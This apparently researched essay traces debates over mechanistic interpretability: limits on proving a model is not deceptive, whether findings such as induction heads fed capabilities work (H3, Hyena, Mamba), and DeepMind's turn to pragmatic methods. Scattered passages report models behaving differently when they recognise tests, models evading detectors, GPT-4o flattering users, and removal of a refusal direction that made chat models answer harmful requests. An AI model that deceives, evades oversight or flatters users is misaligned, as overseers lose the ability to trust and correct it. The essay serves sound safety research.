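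His most important reason was the difficulty of proving a negative. Finding signs of deception could show that a model was dangerous, but failing to find any would be weak evidence that it was safe, because the tools miss features and leave errors in their reconstructions. Researchers also have no correct answer to check their explanations against. He guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the orderly part of a model rather than its long tail of odd rules and special cases, but he wasn't sure. He was also unsure about the forecast as a whole, partly because AI systems might one day do interpretability research themselves.

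One commenter suggested a way to avoid proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that something unwanted could still get in through features that don't mean quite what researchers think. He thought the idea might help if it ever became feasible.

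He still wanted interpretability to be one of several safeguards, and told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. The value of a second safeguard depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Two checks that each miss 20 per cent of deceptive actions will together miss only 4 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 20 per cent if they fail on the same actions. Reading activations and reading text are different enough that their mistakes might not coincide, though nobody can measure this for natural deception without examples of it. The commenter who expected unreadable reasoning pointed out that a developer might also need to convince other people that a model was deceptive, or to use a model safely after finding that it was, and interpretability doesn't obviously help with either.

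Nanda also suggested using interpretability to improve behavioural tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose perfect score on misalignment tests was hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns associated with recognising a test, and when they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering worked better for this than more complex methods. The researchers didn't need a complete list of the model's features, or even an explanation of how it recognised a test.

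## Did interpretability findings speed up AI capabilities?

Some people wanted to keep interpretability results private because engineers might use them to build more powerful AI. Whether engineers have done so is easier to check than most claims in the debate, since they often cite the sources of their ideas. But a citation shows only that a finding inspired somebody. Other people might have done the same work without it, and the makers of the strongest models might never use what came of it.

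### What H3 changed

The case people cited most was H3, a language-model architecture that Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In an ordinary transformer, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model instead reads the tokens in order and keeps a running memory:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

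yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input from the current token, xᵢ is the memory and yᵢ is the output. A, B, C and D are learned during training. The computation these models need grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but they were worse than transformers at predicting language.

To find out why, the team gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears among random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". Attention solved both perfectly. Gated State Spaces, an earlier state-space design, scored 6.8 per cent on the induction task, where guessing would score 5 per cent.

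Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably remember what came after a particular token, or compare tokens that were far apart. H3 adds both abilities by stacking two state-space layers and multiplying signals together between them. In the recall example, it can work like this:

1. The first layer keeps a short record of recent tokens, so at "2" it still holds the information that "a" came just before.
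2. H3 multiplies this record by the current value. The "2" gets through because it follows "a", and the other numbers do not.
3. The second layer stores the "2" for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" appears again, another multiplication lets the stored "2" through to the output.

H3 scored 100 per cent on the induction task and 99.8 per cent on associative recall. The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. It also tried hybrids, in which two of the 12 layers used attention. A transformer of the same size had a perplexity of 20.6, where lower is better:

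| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. In a test of models with 1.3 billion parameters, a hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

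### What came from Anthropic's paper

The induction task came from Olsson's work at Anthropic. As a reason to take such tasks seriously, Fu's team cited that work's argument that the ability to do them accounts for most in-context learning. The evidence for this was weak in large models, but that didn't matter much to people designing an architecture. They needed a test that took little compute and might predict performance on real text, and they could check the prediction by training a model.

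H3 itself also resembles an induction head. Its first layer records what came just before, as the earlier head does, and its second multiplication does the matching. But the team took the multiplications from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, and the state-space layers from several years of work on other kinds of sequence, such as audio. FlashConv, the paper's other main contribution, is a faster way to run state-space layers on graphics cards. It has no evident connection with interpretability, and the team called it critical for reaching a billion parameters.

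Hobbhahn and Chan counted two capabilities papers inspired by induction heads. The second was probably *Hyena Hierarchy*, by Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), which shares several authors with the H3 paper and generalises its design. Hyena replaces H3's state-space layers with long filters that a small network generates, and can alternate filtering and multiplication any number of times.

Poli and colleagues relied on interpretability more openly. They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the tasks harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, to see where rival designs failed. They looked for a replacement for attention because they believed language models use only a small part of what it can do, and they cited Olsson's paper as part of the evidence. They wrote in their acknowledgements that the work would not have been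 possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers. With 335 million parameters, their replacement, Hyena, matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

Interpretability did inspire capabilities research. In an online exchange, one sceptic claimed that work on transparency had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and challenged others to name a major advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone cited the Hyena architecture. The sceptic proposed measuring side effects by recording whether a safety method also raises a model's general scores. That is a sensible check on a training method, but it would have missed Olsson's paper, which didn't improve any model itself but provided a test that other people could design models to pass.

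### Whether somebody would have built it anyway

Acknowledgements are usually generous, so they are weak evidence that Hyena or H3 depended on Anthropic. The H3 paper contains better evidence, which points the other way.

Associative recall was an older test, which Fu's team credited to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others about memory in neural networks. A team unaware of induction heads could have used it to find much the same weakness, though it would have looked milder. Gated State Spaces scored 78 per cent on associative recall, where guessing would score 25, but hardly beat chance on the induction task, so Anthropic's paper probably made the problem easier to see.

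The perplexity figures suggest that the solution also mattered less than it seems. H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points without attention, but by only 0.2 when each had two attention layers. Although Gated State Spaces had failed the induction task, its hybrid beat the transformer by 0.8 points, compared with one point for the H3 hybrid. Two attention layers are enough to form induction heads, which may be why the older design no longer needed H3's additions. The models that the team scaled up were hybrids. This is one comparison at one small size, but it suggests that an engineer could have got most of the hybrid's gain over the transformer without the part that interpretability inspired.

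Other teams working on the problem had published several alternatives to ordinary attention in 2022, and *Pretraining Without Attention* appeared in the same month as H3. Someone would very likely have narrowed the gap within a year or two anyway. The induction-heads paper may have saved some of that time, though nobody can say how much.

### What became of H3

A case study posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in September 2023 described H3 as a real example of a mostly theoretical worry, that interpretability findings could speed up AI capabilities. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to bring powerful AI much closer, because this kind of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The author still took the risk of publishing more seriously afterwards, and suggested learning from how military researchers share results without making them public.

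Chan, who had written his own post on publishing partly out of alarm over H3, commented that the paper should not change anyone's mind much. He knew of other papers that credited interpretability, but thought none had led to a real advance in capabilities, especially not one that lasted as models grew. He attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human knowledge. Chan was not entirely reassured, because so few of these advances last that people learn very little from each case, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

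H3 influenced later work for longer than either of them expected. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits it with being the first to close most of the gap with attention in language modelling, and calls FlashConv a direct ancestor of later code written to suit the hardware. Recall also remained a standard concern, and *Zoology* (2023), a paper on measuring and improving it in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads paper.

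H3's state-space layers still updated their memory by the same rule for every token. In December 2023, three months after Chan's comment, Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba, in which the rule depends on the token, so the model can store some tokens and ignore others. Dao had co-led the work on H3, and he and Gu again used an induction task to show what older designs lacked. Nvidia and IBM have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

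This makes it harder to say that nothing inspired by interpretability has lasted as models grew. But the influence on those models was indirect, passing through several other ideas, and selective memory was a bigger change than anything in Anthropic's paper. The leading companies don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those designs use any of these ideas.

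### Reading an answer out early

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie complained that the concrete application of the logit lens had been to make models run faster, not to catch deception. This interpretability technique applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. If a prediction is already settled halfway through the layers, an engineer can skip the rest. In a 48-layer model, stopping at layer 24 would save about half the computation on that token.

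He admitted that the paper he had in mind did not cite the logit lens and only used a very similar method. That undermines the example as evidence that publishing caused harm. The engineers may have known about the logit lens and failed to mention it, but the simpler explanation is that they wanted faster models and found the method themselves. If so, keeping the logit lens secret would have made no difference. The example does support the view that the same knowledge serves both interpretability and capabilities, since two groups with different aims arrived at nearly the same tool.

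### How much counts as interpretability

Potts's 2025 essay lists successes to show that interpretability improves models, though someone like Soares might count them as warnings. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method to trace a network's answers back to the picture. This is an awkward case for Chan because it advanced the state of the art, although long before the argument about publishing. Potts also credits induction heads with leading to H3 and a later model, BASED, and credits the discovery of register tokens, extra inputs that contain no part of the picture, with improving vision transformers.

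Potts's most important example is positional encoding, the information a transformer uses to locate each token in the text. Early transformers gave every absolute position its own code. Researchers studied what the models learned, found the limits of this scheme and replaced it with others, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. Potts used the example to answer the Bitter Lesson. He argued that a finding need not lead to a design full of human knowledge if it only shows where a model is failing. Positional encodings had also come up in the thread under the H3 case study as one of the few structural improvements that lasted.

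Whether this example matters to the debate depends on the definition of interpretability. If the term includes any careful inspection of a network's internals, even informal inspection, then interpretability has contributed a great deal to AI capabilities. But almost none of that contribution came from the research that Soares and others considered keeping private. Engineers would have kept inspecting their own models even if the safety community had never published any research on circuits.

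Potts was much less positive about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or repair the fault. A commenter on the H3 case study had already claimed that papers using interpretability for capabilities vastly outnumbered those using it for alignment, and blamed exploratory research. The commenter argued that studying transformers in general produces findings that help anyone who builds them, so researchers should study models' values instead. Another participant doubted that the number of papers settled the question. If capabilities are easier, engineers already have several ways to make progress and gain little from one more, while safety researchers who have none could gain a great deal from a single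 workable method. That seems right, but such a method is evidence for interpretability only once safety researchers have found it.

Researchers have also begun to use interpretability directly in training and design, as Potts recommends, but so far without an obvious gain in capabilities. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers were less capable for their size, and Cundy and Gleave's lie detectors were meant to improve a model's honesty rather than its capabilities. The main objection to training against a detector is that the model may learn to evade it, which would be a safety problem even if capabilities didn't improve.

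### Soares's prediction

The weak record so far doesn't refute Soares, who expected serious capability gains only as researchers came to understand AI systems far better than they did in 2023. Researchers can now trace some of the steps behind some answers from commercial models, but they are still far from the understanding he had in mind.

The induction head is the closest thing to a small test of whether interpretability findings speed up capabilities. Less than ten months after Olsson's paper, people outside the safety community had built an architecture around induction heads, as Soares would expect. He would also expect bigger findings to have bigger effects, but there is little evidence of that. Sparse autoencoders were the field's most celebrated advance after 2023, yet none of the improvements that Potts names came from them. However, his list was only a sample, and a company that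 used its own sparse autoencoders to improve a model would have little reason to announce it.

Bushnaq's version of the claim still can't be tested, because nobody can yet write GPT-2 by hand. If interpretability remains about as weak as it is now, people may never find out whether he and Soares were right.

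## What advocates gave up and what they kept

Soares and Bushnaq worried about what would happen if researchers came to understand models almost completely. From 2023 onwards, many researchers pursuing that understanding stopped expecting to reach it, and they lowered their claims in three ways. They settled for explaining part of a model instead of all of it. They offered evidence of safety, where they had once hoped for a guarantee. Some also began to judge their work by its results on chosen tasks instead of by how much it explained. A person can make one of these changes without the others, so it matters which ones each advocate made.

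### Departures and new teams in 2023

Redwood Research stopped doing interpretability research within months of publishing causal scrubbing in December 2022. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Segerie guessed that it stopped because, whatever Redwood wanted to do, it could do better without interpretability. Shlegeris attributed the decision to causal scrubbing's negative results. Redwood went on to design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to evade them.

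In early 2023, Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, the proposal that Segerie liked but thought nobody would use. The company still wanted AI whose reasoning people could follow, but it now hoped to build such systems from understandable steps so that engineers wouldn't have to reverse-engineer a finished network.

Sharkey, who had worked on interpretability at Conjecture, helped Hobbhahn found Apollo Research that year. Bushnaq had joined by September, when he defended interpretability research against Segerie in a public debate, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. In February, Nanda, who was about to join DeepMind's language-model team, told AXRP that the core of the field was taking one trained model and understanding it, "even if this takes a lot of time and a lot of effort".

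### How much of a model researchers had to explain

In December 2023, Nanda debated that ambition with Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model had to account for about 99 per cent of its performance, measured from a baseline that predicts text using only the frequencies of words and word pairs. He roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. Shlegeris suggested the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

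Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that anyone needed 99 per cent. He argued that most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that researchers could study those. He also expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99 per cent very hard to reach. He said he would be notably less optimistic if the field really needed it.

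The best explanations were far from complete. Nanda's favourite example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text. His students' account of the head recovered 77 per cent of its effect on ordinary text, but only 30 to 40 per cent when they made the account more specific. Shlegeris did not consider that a complete explanation. He also denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour induction explains well. Nanda replied that he had never thought induction was all they did. He thought they showed that models are not an incomprehensible mess, although they might also be evidence against the hope that models are perfectly tidy.

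Shlegeris proposed a test of whether partial explanations could capture what makes a large model capable. Researchers would take a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If this closed 80 per cent of the performance gap, the explanation would have captured something important. Greenblatt thought this was much harder than anything the field had done, and Nanda was not very hopeful either.

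The three agreed on more than these exchanges suggest. Nanda accepted that mechanistic work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. Greenblatt still thought it deserved some resources, and was willing to support it for a while, as a government might subsidise a young industry, if researchers eventually compared it with other methods. All three wanted researchers to try real tasks, such as explaining why a chat model refuses a request. Greenblatt suggested testing such an explanation by using it to write innocent-looking prompts that the model would refuse.

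Nanda and several colleagues later studied refusal and found a single direction in the activations of chat models that largely controls whether the models refuse. Removing it made them answer harmful requests. This was a useful partial explanation of the kind Nanda had hoped for, though it left most of the models' computation unexplained.

### Evidence in place of a guarantee

By the time of the dialogue, Nanda had already given up on one kind of guarantee, enumerative safety. He was fairly pessimistic about it because he thought ruling out a deceptive feature would require understanding something like 99.9 per cent of a model.

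Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough to rule out deception because, as Soares had argued, deception might come from how the parts interacted. He thought that evidence from mechanistic interpretability was unlikely to change his odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten, even if the field did well. If developers put the chance that their model is deceptive at 20 per cent, evidence of that strength would lower it to about 2.4 per cent, which may still be too high for a very powerful system. Greenblatt thought that showing a model was deceptive could be much easier, because developers with good tools might find inputs that make it misbehave openly.

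It would also be hard to learn how much to trust a clean result. Shlegeris pointed out that if researchers test their tools on models trained to scheme, they have to decide how much to restrict the people making those models. Tight restrictions may lead to schemers that are unrealistically easy to catch, but without any, the makers can design a model to defeat even tools that would have caught a real schemer.

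By July 2025, Nanda had extended his doubts to every method. He told 80,000 Hours that guaranteeing a model was not deceptive would be like promising that "this human will never betray you".

### From a long shot to a likely modest gain

A year earlier, Nanda was still describing the field in the old way. In his July 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said its core hypothesis was that models learn algorithms people can understand. He said researchers had to learn how to reverse-engineer those algorithms.

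In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said his view had moved from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". He thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go, but said it "just hasn't worked out very well". Wiblin, the interviewer, went further in his introduction, calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The change is smaller than it sounds, because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth as much as a large chance of a moderate one. Nanda did not want people to abandon the field or massively reduce their investment in it. But Wiblin's summary of the interview lists reasons why interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Segerie and Ngo had held a similar view about newcomers in 2023.

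Nanda also kept the vaguest entry on his 2022 longlist, the argument that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing than if they don't. Asked how interpretability would help, he named several uses, including testing, monitoring and investigating incidents, but said he found this simple argument the most convincing.

### Google DeepMind changes its goal

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it asked other researchers to consider doing the same, and recommended roughly this procedure:

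1. Start with an account of how the work could help advanced AI to go well, and choose an important problem that it depends on. The team calls this problem the North Star.
2. Turn the problem into a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run on today's models.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and move to elaborate ones only if those fail.
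4. Keep asking whether success on the task would still count as progress on the original problem.

The fourth step is included because people can do well on a proxy task without solving the problem. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" might score very well and miss any real deception.

The DeepMind team's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised the measured rate of misalignment from zero to about 8 per cent. The team noted that the intervention might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, if the direction Anthropic's researchers subtracted was also related to misalignment, but did not think this had happened.

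Researchers could still explore without a task in mind, but the team advised them to set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their discovery made a difference. It also wanted them to be wary of toy models and of GPT-2 small, which might have quirks irrelevant to frontier models. Much of the field's best-known work would have needed special justification under these rules.

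The team also broadened its subject to include work that either used a model's internals or helped explain the model, where previously it had wanted both. Steering Claude away from recognising tests uses the internals without explaining much, while reading a model's written reasoning may explain its behaviour without using the internals. The team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but considered the distinction unimportant.

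It answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was giving up, and conceded that it was abandoning complete reverse engineering, though it said some part of the field should keep trying. It kept Nanda's belief that part of a model is orderly, and suggested that the field's successes had come from studying that part.

### People who kept the larger aim

In April 2025, three months before Nanda's interview, Amodei wrote that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic also set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

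Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet might be only about 3 per cent of the total. He also thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If that forecast and his forecast for the full scan were both right, those systems would arrive years before the scan was ready. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use for interpretability.

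Even Amodei did not offer a guarantee. He said his scan would have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, and he described it as one tool among several. He compared it to a hidden test set, which developers should keep out of training and use sparingly, because every change they make in response to a result makes the test a little less reliable. He and Nanda therefore agreed about how to use interpretability, but disagreed about how much of a model researchers would be able to read, and how soon. Amodei's confidence should count for a little less because Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from the technology. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a similarly hopeful statement from an interpretability start-up, deserves the same caution.

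A member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied to DeepMind within days, writing in a personal capacity. The reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. The writer also thought that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of AI.

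The evidence was OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models. Wang's circuit in GPT-2 small used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas OpenAI could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours OpenAI because it had trained its models to be readable, while Wang's team had studied an existing one. The writer hoped to build up to a fully interpretable GPT-1 and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2, but admitted that full understanding might not be possible.

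One reply was that complete confidence in an answer about a model is almost certainly impossible, because it would require accounting for the whole model to show that nothing hidden elsewhere could change the answer. The person replying still wanted the research to continue, and objected mainly to making something "probably impossible" the goal. Another reader defended the goal, arguing that acting on a partial signal creates an incentive for models to evade it, while a deeper explanation might show how to correct the fault at its source. This is the best reason to continue the ambitious work, but it depends on the work succeeding before developers need it.

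Bushnaq had kept the ambition by giving up the usual method. In the most upvoted comment on the 2023 dialogue, he imagined a network that draws animals using 50 variables, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", though the part of the network that draws doesn't use those concepts. If researchers set the 50 variables by hand, the network could draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none. Bushnaq concluded that autoencoders may describe patterns in the data instead of the variables the network uses to compute. Another commenter replied that sparse features suit language models better than they suit Bushnaq's network, because language models do many different tasks but only a few at a time.

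### Does task-driven work lose the understanding?

Ngo saw DeepMind's announcement as one more sign that the field was giving up. In response, he repeated his 2023 argument about breakthroughs, this time using Newton and Darwin as examples. He later clarified that other safety research troubled him more, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of it.

Yogesh made a more specific objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and Yogesh argued that pragmatic researchers will keep only the results that beat simpler methods, even if the ones they drop would have taught them more about the model. Yogesh's example was a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers admitted that nobody could tell which part of an activation had produced a description,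 and that the describing model might report things that were not there. Such a tool could improve a score without explaining anything, and could mislead someone who relied on it for safety. Yogesh wanted researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving scores.

DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this by allowing a proxy task to be a test of understanding, such as predicting what happens when someone changes part of a model. A correct explanation can therefore pass without beating a simpler method. The team's example of such a task was the Anthropic exercise in which teams looked for a planted objective, although it noted that some of the solutions amounted to searching the training data for suspicious documents. But the team also wanted explanations to be relevant to safety, so its rules would still exclude the discoveries Ngo cares about, whose relevance nobody can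 see yet.

The history of DeepMind's main example also gives Ngo some support. Jack Lindsey, whose five-person team at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, told DeepMind's researchers that objective tasks helped him check a result at the end but were not especially helpful along the way. His team preferred to pick an interesting question and follow its curiosity until it understood what was going on. DeepMind's team thought Lindsey's unusual success justified this freedom, but that most of its readers should not expect to do as well.

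### What changed DeepMind's mind

The 2023 critics had some direct influence. The acknowledgements in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thank Casper, Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Chan, Potts and several others for making its points earlier and influencing the team's thinking, and Rohin Shah "for being right about many of these points well before we were". The acknowledgements do not name Segerie, though Greenblatt said in the 2023 dialogue that Segerie's post had dissuaded him from writing something similar. Greenblatt thought Segerie had made a good case against mechanistic work but had wrongly extended it to less ambitious ways of using a model's internals, which DeepMind went on to favour.

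The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, well after Casper and the Redwood researchers had made their arguments, so criticism alone had not persuaded it. It measured its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations. It later wrote that it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant. It learned far more from the disappointing comparisons with simpler methods. The team thought that without such tests it would have struggled to conclude confidently that the field was investing too much in autoencoders.

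Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course in public and commented that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Nanda's team attributes much of the change to developments that nobody could have tested in 2023. Models had since become capable enough to show some of the behaviour that safety researchers had only predicted. Before 2025, apart from minor cases, nobody had observed a model behaving differently because it recognised a test. A researcher who followed Casper's advice in 2023 would have had far fewer realistic safety problems to try it on.
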